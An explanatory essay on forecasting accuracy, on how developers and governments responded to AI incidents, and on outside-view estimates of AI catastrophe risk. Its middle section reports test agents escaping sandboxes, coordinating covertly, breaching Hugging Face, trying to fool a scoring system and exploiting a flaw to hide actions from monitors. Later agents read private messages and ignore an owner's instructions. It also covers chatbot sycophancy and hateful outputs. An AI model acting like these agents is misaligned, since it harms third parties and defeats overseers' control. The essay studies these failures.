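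Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments and found that a few people consistently forecast much better than others. He called them superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) compares groups by their Brier scores, which are based on the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, so lower is better. When researchers combined individual forecasts, superforecasters scored 0.146 and ordinary participants 0.195. But superforecasters are about 1.5 percent of a group of volunteers, and they earned the title by answering clearly worded questions, mostly about the next year or two.

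### Two verdicts on the futurists

*The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) looked at predictions about technology at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. Arb, a research firm, searched about a third of their non-fiction and rated each prediction for difficulty and accuracy. Asimov and Clarke got roughly half right, and Heinlein about 35 percent.

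Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were much easier to make, such as that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky concluded that Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke had done about as well as thoughtful people usually do at something they try casually. He thinks people should take today's more careful forecasts about AI a lot more seriously.

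Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist predictions*. He assessed futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and found that all had poor records. He put accuracy at 10 percent for Patrick Dixon, 7 percent for Ray Kurzweil and 3 percent for Michio Kaku, and thought several others were too vague to score. Kurzweil claims to have been right 86 percent of the time. Luu got his 7 percent figure by checking a list that one of Kurzweil's supporters had cited.

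Luu mainly criticizes Kurzweil for assuming exponential growth everywhere and rounding figures up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

The two verdicts differ partly because, except for Kurzweil, they are about different people. Karnofsky, relying on two earlier assessments, calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". The disagreement about Kurzweil is over how to score a prediction that has the right general idea but the wrong date and details. Luu objects to giving credit for a vague resemblance. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu's essay, also attributes much of the dispute to different ways of evaluating a record.

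Neither percentage means much without a measure of how difficult the predictions were. Luu scores the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 percent and explains that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bad ones. Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark and is making a judgement call.

Luu and Karnofsky also draw opposite lessons about forecasts of the distant future. In *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu treats the record of past predictions as evidence against today's long-range ones. Karnofsky expects more effort to make forecasts more accurate. That is plausible but untested over such long periods, and Tetlock's professional experts are a discouraging precedent. Luu did find better predictors, who knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. But he picked them from memory because they had good records, and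 he acknowledges that this could bias his comparison of methods.

### The existential risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity. They worked in teams for four months, explained their reasoning and could earn money by persuading others. Catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10 percent of people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) and Hadshar's separate account of the AI results.

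| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The figures for AI come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult in practice and that people would defend themselves. Those who were worried replied that a system might only need to succeed once, and that companies would hand over important decisions to AI because it was more efficient.

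In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

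The experts may not have been typical. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out. Forecasts of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how people express them. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. The format probably affects regular forecasters less, but this is still a reason not to treat 0.38 percent as precise.

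Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The institute hopes that people with this skill also make more accurate long-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they do. Superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because many of them know one another.

### Who was right by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the outcomes that occurred.

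| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed 10,000.

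The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They may simply have been more optimistic about progress in their own fields. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. Individual forecasters could not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, as Tetlock had found with political experts. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

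Accuracy on these near-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, whether from AI or from the other dangers. The superforecasters gave a lower estimate of extinction risk than the experts, but neither the superforecasters' records nor the experts' better results on AI benchmarks show which group is right. Participants who were very worried about AI and those who were not had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions, so the answers could hardly have favoured either side.

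The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk from AI to look for events by 2030 that would most change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Using short-term forecasts to find such events is better than assuming that anyone who forecasts accurately, on whatever subject, is qualified to judge the risk of extinction. A review by Luke Muehlhauser, mentioned in *Is it so much to ask*, found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

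The underestimation of AI has continued. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

### Which way the errors ran

Forecasters made different errors about what a technology could do, when it would arrive, how it would change society and whom it would hurt. *Futurism's Track Record* reports the impression, formed from reading many old predictions, that educated opinion almost always underestimates what will become possible. Futurists do better on that question but often expect inventions too soon, and hardly anyone foresees the long-term social consequences.

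Two prominent forecasts about nuclear energy were wrong, one too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", but engineers had a reactor running nine years later. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected Americans' children to have electricity too cheap to meter. Americans still pay for the electricity they use.

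The tournament's forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress and overestimated how fast climate technology would. One possible reason is that an AI company needs only one system to pass a test, whereas cheap hydrogen and large-scale carbon capture require an industry to build and run many plants. If so, forecasters will tend to underestimate what machines can do in tests and overestimate how quickly they will come into wide use. Two fields are not enough to establish this, though.

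People have often assumed that a technology would have the same social effects on everyone. Orben notes that early writers on the internet tended to predict either a utopia or a disaster for children. Such forecasts leave out most of what determines the result, such as who uses the technology and for what, so they can't really be called too high or too low.

Forecasts of harm have been wrong in both directions. Midgley expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect, and Ehrlich expected famine to kill hundreds of millions of people. Slow damage seems easier to underestimate than a vivid disaster predicted for a particular date, but this is only a guess, because both lists consist of well-known cases. Nobody knows yet which side in the tournament made the more accurate forecasts of catastrophe. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including what share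 of people in the OECD's mostly rich member countries are working or looking for work, and whether anyone has caused mass casualties with nuclear weapons.

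## What developers and governments did after AI incidents

AI systems have failed often enough for us to check whether developers and governments learn from the failures. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, is meant to help them learn. Its founder, the engineer Sean McGregor, argued that AI companies kept repeating mistakes because their industry lacked a shared record of failures like aviation's. The database's editors collect news reports of harm or near harm from AI systems and group them by event.

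The records contain many repeated incidents. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his photograph. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another wrong match. The next year, to settle Williams's lawsuit, Detroit agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Newspapers around the world covered the story, yet judges have since caught hundreds of other people doing the same.

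The database can't show whether AI is becoming safer to use. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, up from 149 for 2023, but far more people were using AI by then and journalists were paying more attention. Nobody counts how often AI is used, so there is no incident rate comparable to airline deaths per boarding. Companies don't have to report failures to the database, and its editors can't inspect a system or question the people who built it.

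### Chatbots from Tay to GPT-4o

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and some of them set out to teach it racist and antisemitic remarks. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and apologised for overlooking this kind of attack. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion.

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023. In long conversations, it threatened some users and told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The previous November, someone using an earlier test version had complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot was rude. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, which mostly stopped the outbursts, and later relaxed the limit. The company had learned to stop strangers from training a chatbot to be hateful,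 but not to check how a chatbot behaves in long conversations before releasing it to the public.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, a tendency called sycophancy that researchers had described years earlier. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

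OpenAI fixed that update quickly, but complaints about overly agreeable chatbots continued. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that at least eight American states have sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT seems compassionate while it encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves. No court has ruled on these claims, and the allegations may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of those protections don't work as intended.

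A chatbot's flattery is harder to get rid of than the racism of Microsoft's Tay because many users enjoy being flattered. Microsoft was under no pressure from users to bring back Tay, but when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people protested that OpenAI restored paying customers' access to it within days.

Even Tay's failure recurred at another company in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. xAI said a code change had made Grok prone to echoing users' extremist posts for 16 hours, about as long as Tay had lasted. Tay's failure was public knowledge, but nothing required xAI to test for the same problem.

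### The breach of Hugging Face

Developers now also build agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability got out of the isolated computers they were running on and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

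The known damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, and found no access to other customer content. But the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

OpenAI had missed several early warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided the tests could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again.

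OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. A warning had similarly failed to reach the people who needed it before Three Mile Island. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. State attorneys general had already written to the company on 3 August about internal "red flags", according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*

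Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI and the California Attorney General, who later sued the company, give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its own monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and that it traced the connection and notified Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

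OpenAI let outsiders investigate, which is unusual for a software company. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it noted any cut that was important to the conclusions. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's fixes or its internal investigation.

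METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the report. Sagan found a similar problem in nuclear forces, where fear of punishment kept people from reporting mistakes. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted AI investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as American air-crash investigators.

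The investigation still produced a better explanation of the agents' behavior. Early reports described the agents as trying to steal the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system.

### Pauses, repairs and further incidents

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) covers many of the events that followed, up to early October. These are the main steps in the public record:

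| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI identifies its models as the cause |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, and a second pause begins |
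| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a White House accord |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most capable models |
| 14 October | Seven states sue OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety alongside its August pause in training. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models that OpenAI intended to release. The company still had its largest planned training run on hold when it published its report on 26 August.

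OpenAI did not run its best monitoring on the July tests. It calculated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

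Another escape happened on 20 September despite the new arrangements. California alleges that OpenAI detected it within minutes but the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, either OpenAI did not class the alert as severe or its staff broke the new rule. Detection within minutes would still be much better than staff dismissing the signs for weeks.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the second pause to test its defences with teams of agents, which found new ways to escape. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before resuming. In a separate review, METR and Redwood had found other vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security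 overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. This is the most convincing sign of changed conduct, since the company held back a more capable product that it could have sold. However, OpenAI could still release the model without solving the problem.

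The incidents are hard to count. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, presumably including many minor ones. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. California says the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure does not mean 80 attacks succeeded.

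Many of these announcements also concern older events. In October, Transluce, an AI evaluation group, reported failed attempts from May and June to hack a Canadian government website. It could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The disclosures therefore show that companies were searching their records, not necessarily that agents behaved worse after the repairs.

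Some of the failures also appear to have been connected. Anthropic's disclosure, described in Mousicos's *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (2026), came within two weeks of OpenAI's. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported further unauthorised actions by both companies' models during security tests. According to Ofonagoro's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026), incidents at three companies reportedly involved the same outside testing firm. If so, a shared reporting system might have let the other two companies act on the first one's mistake. METR has urged developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

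By late November the problem had spread to products in ordinary use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta's agent, Muse, read an employee's private messages, which Meta calls an isolated incident. A security company also found that two xAI agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its staff's accounts. They got no data, but one owner had told an agent four times not to act on its own.

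### Promises, laws and lawsuits

OpenAI chose to pause, but companies can also abandon safety commitments when keeping them would mean falling behind competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, and removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic made this change five months before the breach, so it can't have been a response to it.

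The European Union postponed its main rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's admission, but lawmakers had agreed on it earlier. The rules mostly cover uses such as hiring and credit, and might not have applied to an internal test. The delay is therefore very weak evidence of how Europe reacted to the breach, though it is some evidence of its general appetite for regulation.

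In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to internal controls and outside auditors. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law, so companies can't drop them when they become inconvenient. Such a law could preserve lessons from past incidents, as aviation rules do, if auditors get enough access to find problems that companies haven't disclosed.

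Members of Congress also responded by proposing legislation. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act aimed partly at models that escape their makers' control.

The states have mostly relied on existing laws. California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and wants a court to order the company to stop and pay penalties. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. That may be a fair complaint, but it also suggests that the whole industry had the same weakness. Such lawsuits can have an effect. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to children.

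### Predictions about warning shots

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". AI safety researchers had argued for years about whether there would be one and whether it would help. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI risk often assumed that no public failure would come before a catastrophe. That assumption now looks wrong, because a fairly serious failure happened in public and did limited direct harm.

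Soares (2022) argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that covid-19 had been a warning about engineered pandemics, and that governments had still done far less than they needed to. Since they had responded so poorly to a disaster that killed millions, he did not expect them to respond adequately to a warning about AI. He considered the objections that AI might require a different kind of government action, and that much depends on the seniority of the officials pressing for a sensible response.

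Government actions since July fit his view reasonably well. The most prominent federal measure is an accord that isn't legally binding, and the states are suing under laws written for other purposes. But his argument was mainly about governments, and the larger changes so far have come from OpenAI. He also asked whether the response would be adequate to the danger, and an institution could change a good deal and still not meet that standard.

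Other people had made predictions that are easier to check. Users of a forecasting site gave an 18 percent chance that a single event would make more than two major AI developers sharply change direction towards safety (*Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*). OpenAI's pauses might count as a sharp change, but there is much less public evidence that two or more other developers made one.

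People also disagreed about whether July's events were a warning at all. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that month that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot, possibly the last. Clément Delangue, the head of the company that was attacked, was much calmer. In Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero". His business is built on sharing models openly, so he has an interest in calm, but the breach does not prove his estimate wrong.

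*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* offers an explanation for such disagreements. It argues that earlier warning shots were wasted because even experts could not agree on what was happening, and that an event changes the minds of people who have already worked out what it would mean. This fits the divided reaction to the breach. It also implies that a warning will affect people who were already worried more than those who most need to hear it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* said in September that society was mostly not waking up to the risk, but that this incident might still be the jolt it needed.

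### Applying the four tests

The breach is too recent for the test of memory to be useful yet. OpenAI passes the test of changed conduct for now, because it stopped training twice, extended its monitoring and delayed a product. These changes count as collective learning only if they last. American households kept their extra flood insurance for several years after a flood, and OpenAI's new rules are only a few months old. The second pause lasted 11 days, and a competitor's release could put much more pressure on the company than it has faced so far.

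Developers have done poorly at applying lessons from one incident to new cases. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had reason to take its own staff's unease more seriously, but in May and June 2026 it let tests continue despite what staff had noticed and monitoring tools had detected. The problem was different, and different people were probably handling it. Microsoft likewise fixed the fault in Tay but did not foresee the one in Bing. It is too early to know whether the companies that sell agents to the public will apply what OpenAI learned from its internal tests.

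Whether OpenAI drew the right lesson depends on why the breach happened. California argues that it was entirely foreseeable because the company tested dangerous models without proper oversight. OpenAI's own test results support this. The company found that the instructions and controls in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests. If carelessness was the main cause, better monitoring should solve most of the problem. But OpenAI also stresses how capable the agents have become, and they found new ways out even after it had strengthened its defences. If the breach happened mainly because of this capability, developers will have to keep updating their defences, and may have to slow development so that the defences can keep up. Further escapes from closely monitored tests would favour capability as the main cause.

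## How to estimate a new risk from past cases

AI incidents so far have been too mild, and span too few years, to show how often AI causes catastrophes. Any estimate has to be based on how often something comparable went wrong in the past. Planners regularly make such estimates for railways and other large projects. This is much harder for an outcome that has never happened, and even a long record without a disaster can mislead.

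### The outside view

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school course about judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long they would need to complete a draft, and all the estimates fell between 18 and 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum design how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

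Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). The first estimates came from an inside view, which starts from the plan and the details of the case at hand. The outside view ignores those details and starts from the base rate in a reference class of similar cases. The expert knew the base rate but hadn't thought of it when he wrote down his own estimate. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique, so they neglect statistics from past cases and forecast too optimistically.

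They thought the same habit makes people too timid about single gambles, since gains on some would offset losses on others. That reasoning doesn't apply to a gamble that risks human extinction, because after a loss nobody would be left to gamble again.

A 2003 article sets out the method in steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class of past cases, finds the spread of their outcomes and guesses where the new case falls within it. The forecaster then moves the guess towards the average, and moves it further if such guesses have been unreliable. According to *The outside view*, planners have used this approach for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram. It does not guarantee an accurate forecast, since the tram opened years late and cost about twice its early budget.

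Risk estimates based on a whole class of past cases are usually better than those based on one or two memorable ones. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found that private-equity investors made better decisions with a reference class than with a few analogies they already knew. Eden relied on one such analogy when he compared Suez with the Rhineland.

### One event, many classes

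The method requires the forecaster to choose a class of past cases, but every event belongs to many classes. In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn invented an example in which Madeira's climate harms nine in ten Englishmen who move there but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. A forecaster might advise an Englishman with tuberculosis to stay at home based on the first class, but to go based on the second.

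A delegate at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol faced the same difficulty, because the two sides compared the petrol with different classes of past cases and neither was wrong about its own class. One class was the lead trades, where the outlook was bad because Alice Hamilton knew of none that was entirely safe. The other was new motor fuels, or new consumer products in general, among which mass poisoning was presumably rare.

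The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This would settle Smith's case if someone had studied Englishmen with tuberculosis in Madeira. But for leaded petrol, the narrowest class, fuels that contain lead, had no past cases, and none of the broader classes was entirely contained in another.

Philosophers usually raise this problem against frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other theories face it as well. Some philosophers say that a probability is a physical tendency, or propensity, of a situation to produce an outcome. They still have to say how to describe the situation, because Smith's tendency to recover depends on whether the description mentions his illness. Others say that a probability measures how strongly the evidence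 supports a claim, and they have to say which evidence.

Hájek concludes that a theory of probability avoids the reference class problem only if it gives no guidance on what to believe. Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, need no reference class if they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But a consistent person may give Smith a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of recovery, and the theory provides no basis for calling either more sensible. If subjectivists add that beliefs ought to follow known frequencies, they have to specify which frequencies, so they need a reference class.

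Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. Smith then has one chance of recovering given that he has tuberculosis, and another given that he is English. This removes the puzzle about which is his true probability, since he has none apart from a condition, but it doesn't tell his doctor which to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) accepts Hájek's point and argues that the real task is to work out which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs about a single case.

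*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical methods can keep the reference class problem small when statisticians make many predictions at once, although these methods can't solve it for an individual. A bank that lends to a million people can check its forecasts against what borrowers in many overlapping groups did, but nobody can check a forecast about one new technology this way.

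### Using the outside view to end an argument

In a 2010 post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about a misuse of the outside view, though he accepted the evidence for it in ordinary cases. In one study, for example, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They also said they usually finished one day before a deadline, so they would have predicted better by relying on that alone.

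He objected to people giving the same advice about self-improving AI. One forum user had classed the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with earlier jumps in the speed of growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860 years and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Extending the series, he expected the next doubling time to be a week or two. Yudkowsky called the exchange "reference class tennis" and said that, if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design.

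He proposed that someone may rely on the base rate alone when there are many past cases and the new case is as similar to them as they are to each other. Essays meet these conditions, but four growth spurts over 600 million years do not. He suspected that people in such disputes often pick the class of past cases that supports what they already believe.

Hanson replied that he had never tried to stop the conversation and had kept arguing about AI long after his forecast. He thinks the two approaches differ only in degree. Outside views rely on surface features that have proved useful elsewhere, while inside views rely on longer chains of reasoning about hidden causes, which are easier to get wrong.

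Yudkowsky's test is good, but few new technologies would pass it, so it is mostly useful for recognizing when to distrust a base rate. He preferred to reason cautiously from causes instead, but that approach has a poor record. Ehrlich reasoned from causes when he predicted mass famine, and Tetlock's experts predicted less accurately than simple rules despite their detailed causal explanations.

People have since come to use the term "outside view" more loosely. *Inside vs. outside view* notes that it has several senses, and that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 replacing it with less ambiguous words. Some people who claim to take an outside view have no class of past cases in mind and just find a prediction too strange to believe.

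### An outcome nobody has seen

If the outcome has never occurred in the chosen class, it would still be rash to conclude that its chance is zero, especially if there have been only a few cases. Bayesian statisticians deal with this by starting from a prior, an estimate made before looking at the cases.

A common choice is a Beta prior, whose two numbers, α and β, work like the imaginary earlier years in Gallagher's model of flood insurance. After n real cases, of which k ended in disaster, the estimated chance that the next one will is:

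(k + α) / (n + α + β)

If α and β are both 0.5, the prior counts as half a disaster and half a harmless case. When no disaster has happened, k is zero and the formula becomes:

0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate is 0.5/8, or 6.25 percent, with 7 harmless inventions and 0.5/82, or 0.61 percent, with 81. It therefore depends a great deal on how finely someone divides up history. The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile could count as three threatening inventions or one, and counting them separately makes the next invention look safer without any change in the world.

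The prior matters at least as much, as the table shows.

| Prior (α, β) | Estimate with no cases | After 7 harmless cases | After 81 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 6.25% | 0.61% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 10% | 1.25% | 0.12% |
| 1, 999 | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.093% |

The top two priors both start at 50 percent, but their estimates differ by about a factor of two because the first counts as two imaginary cases and the second as only one. The bottom prior counts as a thousand, so 81 real cases hardly change it. We can't calculate which prior is right. The prior of 0.5 and 0.5 is popular because it has convenient mathematical properties, but it implies that the first threatening invention had an even chance of ending humanity, which few people would have believed.

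A forecaster who distrusts priors can instead look for rates that are implausible given the record. If each of the 81 inventions had carried a 5.5 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all of them would have been about 1 percent (0.945^81). Rates much above 5.5 percent are therefore hard to believe. With only 7 inventions, the same reasoning rules out only rates above about 48 percent.

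Both calculations assume that each invention carried the same risk, as in Yudkowsky's barrel. They also define disaster very narrowly, as something that kills everyone, so leaded petrol counts as harmless.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) may be the most thorough attempt to apply the outside view to AI catastrophe, though Freitas-Groff calls it a rough, non-academic exercise. It covers superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outdo people at mental tasks in general. He gathered dozens of figures from several reference classes and converted them into estimates of the probability that AGI would cause human extinction within fifty years.

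| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Highest single figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 67% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% | 6.33% |
| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.0645% | 58.5% |
| AI systems to date | 0.072% | 0.139% | 0.104% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% | 0.056% |

The prior for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. His averages ranged from about 0.03 to 4 percent.

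The species class raises the estimate most. It covers what happened to other animals when a much more capable one appeared. About half of all large animal species died out in the millennia after people reached them, as did two-thirds of genera, the broader groups that species belong to. If AGI would be to people as people were to mammoths, the risk is enormous. But chimpanzees and gorillas are also clever, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they have driven no species to extinction. The result therefore depends on how broadly he defines the class. When he spreads the same losses over all eight great ape species, the figure falls from 50 percent to 6.25 percent, and when he spreads them over some 450 primate species, it falls to 0.11 percent.

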